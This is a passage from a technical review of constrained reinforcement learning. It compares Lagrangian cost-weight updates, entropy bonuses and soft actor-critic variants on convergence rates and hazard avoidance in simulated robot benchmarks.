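Lu and colleagues improve on both rates. Their method needs about 1/ε² policy updates with an inner loop and 1/ε⁵ with a single policy update per round. If the policy starts close to the best one for the initial λ, the single-update version needs only 1/ε^3.5. With K updates per round, the exponent is 2 + 3/2^K, or about 2.4 for three updates.

| Method | Policy updates per update of λ | Updates needed for error ε | Extra work to halve ε |
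|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | many | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| Ding and colleagues | one | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |
| Müller and colleagues | one | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times |
| Lu and colleagues, inner loop | many | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| Lu and colleagues, single update | one | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| Lu and colleagues, good starting policy | one | 1/ε^3.5 | about 11 times |

The table leaves out logarithmic factors and constants, and the proofs use different assumptions. Ying and colleagues assume that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency. Lu and colleagues consider this assumption impractical and do without it. All these rates are upper bounds for problems with finitely many states and actions, where the algorithm can compute values exactly. Ding and colleagues and Lu and colleagues also cover policies built from fixed features of states and actions, if the features fit the values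 closely enough, but none of the rates covers deep neural networks.

Faster convergence is possible in special cases. With a single cost limit, Ying and colleagues can find λ by repeatedly halving an interval, and the number of updates grows only with the square of log(1/ε). Ramirez and colleagues did this kind of search by hand over seven training runs, but here entropy guarantees that a suitable weight exists. Ding and colleagues get a similar rate without entropy by taking a trial step before each real one, but Lu and colleagues point out that this rate depends on constants that may be unbounded.

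Müller and colleagues also bound the violations that occur while the agent learns in an unknown environment. The total over N runs, calculated without letting slack in some runs offset violations in others, grows no faster than N^0.93. The bound on the average violation per run therefore shrinks as N^−0.07, so halving it takes about 20,000 times as many runs. In their simulations the method did much better than this bound, but only after they replaced the theoretical settings with ones found by trial.

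### The price in return and cost

The entropy bonus moves the solution away from the policy with the best return. Ying and colleagues show that the loss of return is at most

α log|A| / (1 − γ)

where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the bound is 1.4, on returns that cannot exceed 100 if the reward per step is at most 1. The actual loss can be much smaller. For the three-route robot with a limit of 2 and α = 1, the bound is 1.1, but the robot loses only 0.12 by sometimes taking the middle route. At α = 0.1 it loses about 0.002.

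Reducing α to lower this loss also makes the dual function more sharply curved, so λ has to move more slowly. Lu and colleagues prove that the basic version of their method, with one cost limit, converges for step sizes up to α(1 − γ)³, which is 10⁻⁸ at α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. If the cost is at most 1 per time step, J_C − d is never more than 100, so λ would need at least a million updates to rise from 0 to 1. No practitioner would choose such a small step size, so the proof has little bearing on the settings that people use.

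The penalty on λ² has a price too. With a penalty coefficient μ, the update comes to rest where

J_C − d = μλ

so the final policy slightly exceeds the limit whenever λ is positive. Ding and colleagues avoid this by training with a slightly stricter limit than the real one.

They also compared methods on a small problem. The standard unregularized method oscillated and ended on a policy that broke the limit, while the regularized one oscillated at first, then settled within the limit with slightly less reward than the best method. Müller and colleagues saw the same contrast and found that the amount of regularization controlled the size of the oscillations. But both teams regularized the policy and λ together, so it is unclear from their experiments how much of the damping came from entropy.

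### Soft actor-critic with two adaptive weights

Soft actor-critic already has an entropy coefficient, and its authors later added a rule that adjusts it during training. The designer sets a target entropy H̄, and α becomes the multiplier of a second constraint, that the policy's entropy should be at least H̄. Adding a cost limit gives an algorithm with two multipliers, which Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, set out in full. (They write β for the cost weight.)

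The algorithm stores past steps in a replay buffer and repeatedly samples from them. Each step contains a state s, an action a, a reward r, a cost c and a next state s′. The algorithm then samples an action a′ for s′ from the current policy and makes five updates.

1. The reward critic Q_r moves towards r + γ[Q_r(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)].
2. The cost critic Q_c moves towards c + γQ_c(s′,a′).
3. The policy changes to raise the average of Q_r(s,a) − α log π(a|s) − λQ_c(s,a), with a drawn from the current policy.
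4. The coefficient α rises if the policy's average entropy is below H̄ and falls if it is above.
5. The cost weight λ rises if the average of Q_c is above d and falls if it is below.

The entropy bonus for a single action is −α log π. The reward critic includes this bonus, so the policy gets credit for reaching states where it can act randomly later. The algorithm compares the cost critic's output with the limit d, and that output excludes the bonus. If the cost critic included it, then for a robot that picks evenly among four directions, with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the cost estimate would shift by up to 28 units, which is more than many cost limits.

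The limit applies to the cost from the start of a run, but the update for λ averages Q_c over states in the replay buffer, many of which older policies visited. If those policies spent more time near hazards than the current one does, λ can rise even though the current policy is within the limit.

Yang and colleagues keep the weights positive by writing each one as log(1 + eˣ) and adjusting x. With plain gradient steps, λ then moves about 44 times more slowly at 0.1 than at 1 for the same excess cost. The penalty would therefore be slow to return after a long safe period has brought λ close to zero. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (Kobayashi, 2023) avoids the same problem for α with a different update rule.

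### How the two weights can conflict

Suppose the only safe path is a narrow corridor between hazards. As λ rises, the robot learns to steer precisely, which lowers its entropy. Once the entropy is below the target, α rises and makes the steering more random. The robot then hits the hazards, and λ rises again.

Both weights may settle at larger values, but not if the entropy target and cost limit are incompatible. For the three-route robot, no policy that meets a cost limit of 0.1 has an entropy above 0.20. With an entropy target of 0.5, at least one requirement is always unmet, so the weights keep growing and the return has less and less influence on the policy. Fixing this requires lowering the target or relaxing the limit, because no learning rate can make the two compatible.

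The two updates interfere even when both requirements can be met. The same step in λ changes the cost more when the algorithm lowers α. For the three-route robot, a step size of 0.3 for λ is safe at α = 1 but far too large at α = 0.1. The convergence proofs above all assume a fixed α, so they do not apply to an algorithm that also adjusts α towards a target. Yang and colleagues keep α fixed when they train their safe "guide" policy, which avoids this interaction.

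### Side effects of a fixed entropy target

Kobayashi argues that the usual rule for α usually holds the policy's entropy at the target H̄ instead of maximizing it. The target is meant to be a lower bound, above which the policy should be as random as the task allows. But the rule lowers α whenever the entropy is above H̄, so the entropy usually settles there. A designer could keep entropy constant more simply by adding a fixed amount of noise.

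The usual entropy target for continuous actions is −1 per action dimension, which is the entropy of a motor setting drawn uniformly from an interval of width 0.37 within the full range of −1 to 1. This much randomness may be harmless on an open floor but too much in a corridor. Because the rule uses average entropy, the policy can be precise in the corridor if it is more random elsewhere, but the designer has no direct control over where it is more random.

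For discrete actions, Kobayashi cites an entropy target of 98% of the maximum. If a robot choosing among four directions met this target in every state, it could take its preferred direction at most about 36% of the time. That much randomness next to a hazard would make a low limit on hazard cost very hard to meet.

Kobayashi adds a second network that learns how far above H̄ the entropy should be in each state. In simulation, the modified algorithm withstood adversarial disturbances better than the original, and it also ran on a real robot. But the tests did not include a cost limit, and greater robustness to disturbances does not necessarily mean fewer steps in hazards. The method also requires training the extra network and choosing a tolerance.

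### How much tuning remains

Adaptive methods still need tuning, although they are often presented as a way to avoid it. A fixed weight is a single number, while soft actor-critic with learned multipliers for cost and entropy needs a cost limit, an entropy target, and a starting value and learning rate for each multiplier. PID control replaces the single learning rate with three gains, and Stooke and colleagues also smooth the proportional and derivative terms because their cost estimates are noisy.

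Comparing methods by their number of settings is a little unfair, because the settings matter in different ways. If training converges, the learning rate, the gains and the initial λ affect only how the robot gets to its final policy. The cost limit, the entropy coefficient or target, and any penalty on λ² affect which policy it ends up with. If the robot trains in simulation, the first group therefore needs to be only roughly right. If it trains in the real world, every overshoot is a real accident. Yang and colleagues make this objection to soft actor-critic with a cost multiplier, because it finds a safe policy only at the end of training.

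The best evidence for adapting the weights is that the same settings can work for several limits. Stooke and colleagues trained the four-legged robot with limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 using the same gains, and the proportional term damped the oscillations at all four. A designer using fixed weights would have to search for a new λ for each limit. On four combinations of robot and task, the proportional term also reduced total violations for every K_I below about 0.1, so the choice of K_I mattered less.

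They chose their gains by hand, however, and the gains have to grow in proportion to the rewards unless the algorithm rescales the gradients. In the comparison by Ding and colleagues, who gave every method the same step size of 0.1, PID control hardly oscillated but ended with a return far below the best. The low return may be due more to the settings than to the method.

The initial λ matters most when it is far too low. Starting from zero with K_I = 0.001, dual ascent reaches a multiplier of 1 only after a net excess cost of 1,000 units, summed over updates. Stooke and colleagues say theory offers little guidance on the starting value. Once they balance the reward and cost gradients, 1 becomes a natural choice, although they still started from 0 in their tests.

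If no policy can meet the cost limit, λ grows without bound, so many algorithms cap it. The theory gives a cap that is certain to be high enough, but calculating it requires knowing how far below the limit some policy can stay. At γ = 0.99, the cap that Lu and colleagues use is about 200 if this margin is 1 unit of discounted cost, and about 2,000 if it is 0.1.

Even the newest methods require the user to choose several settings. Besides a starting policy and a starting λ, the algorithm of Lu and colleagues takes an entropy coefficient, a step size for λ, a penalty on λ² and three iteration counts. They compared it with five earlier methods, including another from 2026 that adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian. For every method, they searched a grid of settings and kept the best variant whose final policy missed the limit by no more than 0.001. Theirs converged fastest and without oscillating,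 after 50 preliminary updates to the policy. This compares the methods fairly at their best, but the results required a search over settings, on problems small enough that many runs take little compute. They leave tests on large control tasks to future work.

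## Tests of entropy bonuses near hazards

Keswani and colleagues add an entropy bonus to a constrained problem to help the agent explore, but the bonus also changes the final policy. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether this makes the agent safer. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues found that the bonus kept trained agents away from hazards. Zhang and colleagues, who argue that entropy can mislead training, found that the bonus made simulated vehicles and drones fail.

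### A cliff with a fence

Massiani and colleagues start with a small grid adapted from a textbook. The agent begins in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the right-hand column. Three cells in the middle of the bottom row are a cliff. The agent can move in four directions, and each move reduces its reward by 1 until it reaches the target. It then stays at the target, where it loses no more reward and keeps collecting entropy by choosing among four moves that have no effect.

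In the fenced version, the agent cannot enter the cliff, so it has three moves instead of four in a cell beside it. The entropy there is at most log 3 (about 1.10), compared with log 4 (about 1.39) elsewhere. At α = 1, the maximum entropy bonus per step is therefore about 0.29 lower beside the cliff.

The effect also reaches cells farther from the cliff. An agent two cells away has all four moves, but one leads to a cell with less entropy. The softmax policy makes that move less likely, which lowers the entropy of the agent's current cell too. This gives the agent a reason to avoid that cell, though a weaker one than for the cell next to the cliff.

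At a low temperature α, the agent's most likely path runs close to the cliff. As α rises, the path bends away from the cliff and takes longer to reach the target. When the agent maximizes entropy alone, its most likely path from the left side leads to the top-left corner and stays there. The agent would have full entropy forever at the target, but discounting makes the low entropy near the cliff outweigh that later gain.

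Massiani and colleagues prove that the total entropy of the best safe policy never falls as α rises. The same argument shows that a higher cost weight never raises the cost. But they do not prove that the most likely path moves away from the hazard, and the evidence for that comes from experiments. An agent could, for example, gain entropy by wandering in an open area and then pass the cliff at the same distance as before.

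They also considered a simpler measure of robustness, the number of safe actions in each state the agent visits, but rejected it because a state can have many safe actions that mostly lead to states with few. The policy's entropy works better because it gives the agent no credit for those actions if the agent avoids them.

### Penalties that compete with entropy

Most environments have no fence. In the open version of the grid, the agent can step off the cliff, which incurs a one-time penalty p and traps it. It then receives the full entropy bonus and no per-step penalty, just as it would at the target. Without p, the cliff would be as good as the target and easier to reach.

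The theorem about this problem counts an action as unsafe if failure is unavoidable afterwards. A car going too fast to stop before a wall has not crashed yet, but it has no safe action left. For any positive α and any risk level δ, some finite penalty keeps the probability of every unsafe action at or below δ and brings the policy as close as the designer likes to the best policy that is barred from unsafe actions. No finite penalty makes the probability zero, because a softmax policy gives every action some chance. But once δ is low enough, an unsafe action is never the most likely one, so the mode policy is completely safe.

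A single choice shows the difference. Suppose a cell has three equally good safe moves and one unsafe move that is worth p less. The agent makes the unsafe move with probability

exp(−p/α) / (3 + exp(−p/α))

At α = 1, a penalty of 3.5 reduces this risk to 1%, and a penalty of 5.8 reduces it to 0.1%. At α = 4, reaching the same risk levels requires penalties of 14 and 23. The mode policy is safe at any penalty above zero.

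On the cliff, Massiani and colleagues found that the smallest penalty that makes the mode safe also grows with the temperature α, and any fixed penalty becomes inadequate at a high enough temperature. In the open grid every cell has four moves, so at a very high temperature the agent moves almost uniformly at random, even at the edge, where it steps off about a quarter of the time. A higher temperature therefore keeps the agent away from the cliff only if the penalty rises with it.

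The penalty also has to be larger if it comes late. If the crash comes 20 steps after the unsafe action, a discount factor of 0.95 means that only 36% of the penalty counts toward the value of that action. The designer can reduce this delay by penalizing earlier signs of trouble, such as high speed near a wall.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the outcome of each action is certain. On a slippery floor, where outcomes are uncertain, even the action the agent is most likely to take could end in an accident.

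### A pendulum and a hopping robot

Massiani and colleagues then trained soft actor-critic on two simulated machines at ten fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1, with 25 random seeds for each. After training, they ran each mode policy for 100 episodes and disturbed it by adding a random number between −ε and ε to every motor command. They counted an episode as a success if the machine did not fail.

The pendulum starts upright, and its motor can apply a torque between −2 and 2. The reward is highest at a lean of 40°, which the motor is too weak to hold. The episode ends with a penalty of 90 if the lean reaches 90°. An agent that maximizes only return leans as far as it can without falling, while agents trained at higher temperatures stood more upright.

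The other machine, Hopper, is a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. A fall ends the episode with a penalty, which the paper gives as 500 in its description and 300 in its list of settings. Hopper's motor commands range from −1 to 1.

| α in training | Pendulum, ε = 1 | Pendulum, ε = 2 | Hopper, ε = 0 | Hopper, ε = 0.5 | Hopper, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
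| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

Higher temperatures clearly helped against strong disturbances, with a large effect on the pendulum. The Hopper results were less consistent. With no disturbance, the robots trained at α = 1 failed in 11% of episodes, while those trained at α = 0.8 almost never did. Results also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points at α = 1 and ε = 1.

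Some of the Hoppers trained at high temperatures stood still and collected the reward for staying upright. The success rate counts only failures, so a robot that stands still can score very well. Massiani and colleagues call standing still arguably the most robust behaviour and warn that a high temperature, or a minimum entropy target, can prevent an agent from completing its task. The robots that still hopped moved more slowly, and average return fell as α rose for both types of robot.

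It is also unclear how much of the robustness comes from keeping more safe actions available. Unlike the cliff episodes, these ended at failure, so a robot that fell lost all the entropy bonuses it could have collected later. The researchers note that this loss acts as an extra penalty that grows with α. Raising the temperature α in these tests therefore also raised the effective penalty for falling. Running the same tests with entropy bonuses continuing after a fall would separate the two effects.

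Practice with random actions may also have helped. In the textbook cliff problem, an agent that sometimes moves at random, and accounts for this when it values its actions, learns to stay away from the edge without any entropy bonus. Massiani and colleagues cite this as a related observation. A robot trained at α = 1 has also practiced recovering from its own random commands much more than one trained at α = 0.1.

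### How entropy can favour the wrong branch

Zhang and colleagues built a two-decision problem in which entropy has the opposite effect. Each action is a number between −1 and 1. In the first decision, a negative number leads to a "good" state and any other number leads to a "bad" one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other action gives −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. The run then ends.

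The best policy is to go to the good state and choose a number near zero. To find out what an agent with an entropy bonus does, calculate the soft value of each state, using an integral because the actions are continuous. At α = 1, and ignoring the small effect of discounting:

Good state: log(0.2e¹ + 1.8e⁻²⁰) = −0.61

Bad state: log(2e⁻¹) = −0.31

The numbers 0.2, 1.8 and 2 are the widths of the ranges of actions that lead to each reward. The bad state has the higher soft value. In the good state the agent earns 1, but has to choose its actions from a range of width 0.2, for an entropy of log 0.2, or −1.61. In the bad state it loses 1, but can choose any action, for an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. The difference in entropy is 2.30, which outweighs the difference of 2 in reward.

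The −20 term is negligible unless α is large, so the soft values at other temperatures are approximately

Good state: 1 − 1.61α

Bad state: −1 + 0.69α

They are equal at α = 2/log 10, or about 0.87. Below that temperature the good state wins.

| α | Good state | Bad state | Chance of choosing the good state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | −0.86 | 99.95% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.65 | 85% |
| 1 | −0.61 | −0.31 | 42% |
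| 2 | −2.22 | 0.39 | 21% |

Increasing the largest penalty from −20 to −200 makes no difference to the agent's failure. At α = 1 the agent already avoids the actions that carry this penalty almost completely, and they contribute only about four billionths to the sum inside the logarithm. Reducing the penalty would do more to attract the agent to the good state. With a penalty of −2, the good state's soft value is −0.24, which is higher than the bad state's, but the agent then chooses a losing action on 31% of its visits to the good state.

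A larger penalty in the bad state does work. At α = 1, the agent chooses the good state more often than the bad one once the bad state's loss exceeds 1.30, and with a loss of 2 it chooses the good state 67% of the time. At α = 2, the loss has to exceed 3.6. This agrees with the result on the cliff, where a large enough penalty on every failure makes the mode safe and the required penalty grows with α. In the original problem, only one of the two ways to fail has a large penalty.

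The exact softmax policy at α = 1 still reaches the good state 42% of the time. Soft actor-critic did worse because its policy is a single bell curve, squashed to fit the range of actions, which cannot cover both branches well. Zhang and colleagues found that it settled in the middle of the range that leads to the bad state, so almost every run ended in the bad state. PPO, trained with no entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state.

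They also prove that in any problem with continuous actions, a designer can insert extra states that leave the best ordinary policy unchanged but make the best entropy-regularized policy do anything the designer wants at a chosen state. In each inserted state, one range of actions continues the run as before and another ends it. The widths of these ranges and the reward for ending the run determine the state's soft value. By doing this everywhere, the designer can make the entropy-regularized agent earn the lowest possible return in the original problem. This rules out any general guarantee that entropy is harmless, but it doesn't show how often such traps occur in practice, because the designer chooses the inserted states to be as misleading as possible.

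### Vehicles, drones and walking robots

To look for the effect in more realistic tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic at α = 0.2 with PPO without an entropy bonus, using five random seeds. Soft actor-critic did worse on three tasks:

- steering a wheeled vehicle along a curved path at high speed
- flying a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) along a path by setting each rotor's speed
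- walking with Opencat, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints

Soft actor-critic learned well on the quadrotor when a simplified model left two of the rotors out of the task. When the agent controlled all four, soft actor-critic always failed, while PPO succeeded.

They examined individual moments to see why. In one, the vehicle is about to leave its path, and only a small range of steering and braking commands will bring it back. A critic trained without entropy gave the highest values to commands in that range, but the soft critic gave the highest value to a command that took the vehicle further off course. Once the vehicle is well off the path, all commands are about equally bad, so the policy can be very random there and collect a large entropy bonus.

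In the two-decision problem, a temperature of 0.2 is low enough for the agent to choose correctly almost every time. But a quadrotor needs precise control of four rotors at every step. If each rotor has to stay within a tenth of its range, flying precisely lowers the entropy bonus by 0.2 × 4 × log 10, or about 1.8 per step. The task subtracts 5 from the reward at each step for every unit of distance from the target, so the drone could fly imprecisely, drift about 0.37 units further away, and still receive the same total of reward and bonus.

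Entropy helped on three other tasks. In one, an agent earns 500 for getting round a wall to a goal and loses 200 for hitting the wall. PPO got stuck in front of the wall because moving straight ahead brought immediate reward for progress, and its policy narrowed before it had tried going round. Soft actor-critic found the way round. It also did better at balancing a two-link arm and on the standard Hopper task, where entropy led the robot to lean forward, which looked like a poor move at that stage of training but led to faster hopping later.

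Soft actor-critic and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so this comparison alone cannot show that entropy caused the failures. A better test is a modified soft actor-critic that changes only how entropy affects the policy's updates. It trains a soft critic, which includes future entropy, and a plain critic, which does not. For each state, it samples several actions and compares the patterns of values the two critics give them. The policy update uses the soft critic unless the patterns differ too much, in which case it uses the plain critic for that state. The update still rewards randomness in the current state, so the change removes only the credit for future entropy.

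| Average return | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| Soft actor-critic, two critics | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The modified version nearly halved the quadrotor's losses, which is good evidence that future entropy was part of the problem. It also improved the vehicle's results by a large margin, but those results varied a lot between runs. Adjusting α automatically helped on the vehicle but hurt on the quadrotor, probably because it applies the same temperature to every state, including those that need precision. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend the two-critic version as a practical algorithm, because comparing critics across the whole range of actions is unrealistic with many motors.

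None of these tasks has a separate hazard cost. The vehicle loses reward for leaving its path, and the quadrotor loses reward for tilting or falling behind. The results show that entropy can prevent precise control, but not how a cost weight would have changed the outcome.

### Entropy over visited states

Some methods reward a different kind of entropy. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, train agents with no task reward at all to spread their time as evenly as possible over states and actions, subject to a safety limit. The objective is the entropy of the occupancy measure ν(s,a), the discounted share of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair. If ν(s) is the share for a state, this entropy splits into two parts:

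−Σ ν(s,a) log ν(s,a) = −Σ ν(s) log ν(s) + Σ ν(s) H(π(·|s))

The last term, the action entropy, is the average entropy of the agent's choices and equals (1 − γ)H for the H used so far. The other term, the state entropy, measures how evenly the agent spreads its time over states. An agent that stays in one cell and picks at random among four moves that have no effect has an action entropy of log 4 and a state entropy of zero. An agent that follows a fixed tour of 100 cells, spending equal time in each, has an action entropy of zero and a state entropy of log 100, about 4.6.

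State entropy gives the agent a direct reason to enter hazards. The bonus for spending a little more time in a state-action pair is −log ν(s,a) minus a constant, so it grows without limit as the pair becomes rarer. An unexplored hazard therefore offers the largest bonus. Wolf and colleagues tested this on FrozenLake, a grid with four holes, and the agents that maximized entropy without a safety limit entered the holes.

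This bonus also depends on how often the agent visits a state over the whole run, which rules out methods based on the Bellman equation. Wolf and colleagues instead estimate the visit frequencies from a batch of runs, calculate temporary rewards from them, update the policy and repeat. To enforce the limit, they subtract a multiple of the squared excess cost.

On the grid, each hole has a cost of 50, every other cell has a cost of −0.001, and the average cost must not exceed zero. The agent can therefore spend about 0.002% of its time in holes. Over the last 1,000 rounds of training with 10 seeds, 97% of the penalized agents' policies came within 0.1 of the limit. The figure was 65% for a method that adjusts a multiplier, because its cost kept oscillating. The penalized agents' entropy was only slightly lower than that of agents with no limit.

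Another test used a pole on a moving cart, where the cart has to stay within 2 units of the centre. To explore widely, the agent has to swing the pole up, which takes large movements of the cart. As entropy rose during training, the cart moved closer to the limit. In the last 500 rounds, 97% of the policies were within 0.1 of the limit, compared with 70% for the other method.

Setting the penalty too high did little harm apart from slowing training. On the grid, raising its weight from 0.005 to 100 slowed convergence from about 2,200 rounds to 10,000. Lowering the cost of a hole from 50 to 2 meant that the weight had to be larger to achieve similar results.

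### Scarce options beside the hazard or on the safe path

The results for action entropy are easier to reconcile if we compare the fraction f of actions that are acceptable in each state. If the acceptable actions are all equally good, an agent that takes only those actions loses α log(1/f) in entropy bonus. The loss is 0.29α beside the fenced cliff, where f is 3/4, and 2.30α in the good state of the two-decision problem, where f is 1/10. In both cases, entropy pushes the agent away from the state with fewer acceptable actions, which is next to the danger at the cliff but is the only way to succeed in the two-decision problem.

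Suppose a robot can reach its goal in ten steps, either through a wide hazard zone or along a narrow corridor. All four of its steering commands work equally well in the hazard zone, but only one avoids the hazards on either side of the corridor. The route through the zone then has 10 log 4, or 13.9, more entropy, while the corridor avoids ten unsafe steps. If the returns are equal, the robot prefers the corridor only when λ is above 1.39α. If it could instead go around the zone across an open floor, with four good commands at every step, any positive λ would be enough to make it avoid the zone.

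The effect of entropy also depends on what happens after a failure. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that have no reward and maximize only the entropy of their future paths. A dead agent has only one action forever, so its future entropy is zero, and this alone makes the agents avoid death. In one test, an agent moved through four rooms with food in each and lost energy at every step. It wandered widely when it had plenty of energy, but went to the food with almost no randomness when its energy was low.

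This agent gave up entropy for a few steps to keep it in all the later ones. In the two-decision problem, the run ends soon on either branch, so the agent has no long future to protect. On the open cliff, the agent even benefits from failing if there is no penalty, because it keeps its full choice of moves and stops losing reward.

How the objective counts entropy can also remove the repulsion. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that the agent no longer prefers states with more available actions if a KL penalty towards a reference policy replaces the entropy bonus. With a reference uniform over the available moves, a cell beside the fence with three moves is as good as an open cell with four. A death state with a single action has the lowest possible penalty, zero, so the agent has no reason to avoid death either. On the open cliff, where every cell has four moves, the agent still keeps away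 from the edge if the penalty for falling is large enough.

### Sampled actions and most likely actions

A safety result for the mode policy is weak evidence about the policy that samples its actions, and vice versa. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) defines a separate expected cost for each. The agent learns with random noise added to its actions and acts without the noise after training.

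They prove that this procedure can reach the best deterministic policy within the cost limit, assuming among other things that small changes in the actions cause only small changes in return and cost. If changing one action by a small amount changes the total cost by at most L times that amount, then noise with a standard deviation of σ on each of d motors, over T steps, changes the expected cost by at most LTσ√d. This bound is useful on an open floor, but at the edge of a hazard, where a tiny change in steering decides whether the robot goes in, L can be so large that the bound is useless.

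Switching off a policy's randomness can make a robot safer or more dangerous. In the three-route problem at α = 0.1, it lowers the expected cost from 1.61 to 0 when λ = 1.01. When λ = 0.99, it raises the cost from 2.39 to 4, because the short route through the hazards is the most likely one and the mode policy always takes it. The mode also does worse in the two-decision problem at α = 1, where the sampled softmax policy reaches the good state 42% of the time and its mode never does. The guarantee of Massiani and colleagues avoids this problem only because it requires a penalty large enough to make every unsafe action less likely than some safe one. A designer who tunes λ on the sampled policy but deploys the mode therefore has to measure the cost again.

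### Accidents during training

The agent has to sample its actions while it learns, so the guarantee for the mode does not apply until training is over. If a robot near a hazard has a 1% chance of taking an unsafe action at each step, it has a 63% chance of taking at least one in 100 such steps.

For the same reason, a higher temperature can cause more accidents during training and fewer afterwards. While the robot learns, it acts more randomly, and a fixed penalty restrains it less. If the penalty is still large enough for the mode to be safe, the trained robot may keep a wider margin from hazards once its randomness is turned off.

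The experiments provide little evidence about the size of this trade-off. Massiani and colleagues report failures only for trained policies, and Wolf and colleagues give percentages only for the end of training, so neither study counts the accidents earlier in training.

A common compromise is to start with a high temperature α and lower it during training. Massiani and colleagues advise against this when robustness matters, because the wider margin comes from the entropy bonus in the final objective. If α falls to zero, the best policy again takes the shortest path along the edge.

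## Experiments that vary the cost weight

In theory, raising the cost weight λ never increases the hazard cost of the optimal policy, and that policy's behaviour can change abruptly when λ crosses a threshold. Trained agents are rarely optimal, so experiments are needed to find out how they respond to λ.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried fixed weights of 1, 5 and 50 on simulated robots. In one task, Ant-Circle, a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle, but the safe zone is narrower than the circle and every step outside it costs 1. They added to this cost the estimated probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, so the robot gets some warning near the boundary. With a weight of 1, the robots maximized reward and accumulated very high costs. With a weight of 5, they minimized cost and never learned to earn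 any reward. The paper's own method, which recalculates the weight at every update, held the cost close to a chosen limit while still earning reward.

A threshold between 1 and 5 could explain why the robots became cautious, but probably not why they earned nothing. If a robot can earn some reward inside the safe zone, perhaps by running in a smaller loop, that scores higher than earning nothing, whatever the weight. The heavier penalty probably interfered with learning. A robot that can't run yet earns little by moving and is penalized each time it stumbles across the boundary, so it may learn to keep still before it learns to run.

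### Safety Gym and Safety Gymnasium

Most later tests use shared benchmarks such as Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019. Its tasks include the goal task from the running example, pressing buttons, and pushing a box to a target. The cost signal counts steps in hazard zones as well as other unsafe contacts, such as pressing the wrong button.

Safety Gymnasium, released by Ji, Zhang and colleagues in 2023, includes navigation tasks of this kind and adds velocity tasks, in which a simulated body such as the one-legged Hopper or the two-legged Walker2d earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost for each time step above a speed limit. Return and cost conflict directly in the velocity tasks because speed produces both, while in the navigation tasks they conflict only where a hazard lies on a useful route.

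According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two benchmarks popularized PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with a cost weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. Researchers have compared new methods against it for years, but they can learn little from it about which trade-offs the tasks allow.

### Twenty-five weights on eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues measured those trade-offs in a study revised in March 2026. They used four navigation tasks (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), all with Point, a simple robot that can turn and move forwards or backwards, and four velocity tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant). On each task they trained agents with 25 fixed weights from 0.1 to 10, each about 21% larger than the one before, using ten random seeds per weight. Each run lasted 35 million steps, and they averaged return and cost over the last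 5%. Including a further comparison of fixed and adaptive weights, the study took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 CPU core-hours.

After smoothing the results, they plotted return against cost and found three shapes of frontier:

- On Circle, return rises steeply until the cost reaches about 20, then flattens.
- On Button, the frontier is roughly straight.
- On Hopper, it is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

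A limit of 25 therefore affects each task differently. Relaxing it adds little return on Circle, while on Button return keeps rising roughly linearly with cost. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing methods at two or more limits per task, such as 20 and 150 on Circle and 5, 200 and 400 on Hopper.

They also read off the weight at which the smoothed cost curve crosses each limit:

| Task | λ for a cost of 10 | λ for a cost of 25 | λ for a cost of 400 |
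|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1.07 | 0.80 | – |
| Goal | 4.67 | 2.31 | – |
| Button | 7.95 | 4.33 | – |
| Push | 2.24 | 0.73 | – |
| Hopper | – | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Walker2d | – | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah | – | 1.70 | 0.79 |
| Ant | – | 1.28 | 0.61 |

The weights that match a limit of 25 differ by a factor of six. On Push, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 triples the matching weight. Hopper's weight for a cost of 400 is below the smallest weight in the sweep, so it is less reliable than the others.

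Cost fell as λ rose on all eight tasks, as expected in theory for optimal policies. Return also fell on six of them, but on Push and Hopper it rose slightly over small ranges of λ, which could not happen with an optimal agent. Spoor and colleagues suggest that smoothing across seeds with widely varying results may have caused these rises.

### Fixed and adaptive weights at two limits

For each task and limit, they then compared the fixed weight in the table with two adaptive methods. One was dual ascent, which they call a gradient update, and the other was PID control. They tested the navigation tasks at limits of 10 and 25 and the velocity tasks at 25 and 400. Here are some of the results, with average return first and average cost second:

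| Task and limit | Fixed λ | Gradient update | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
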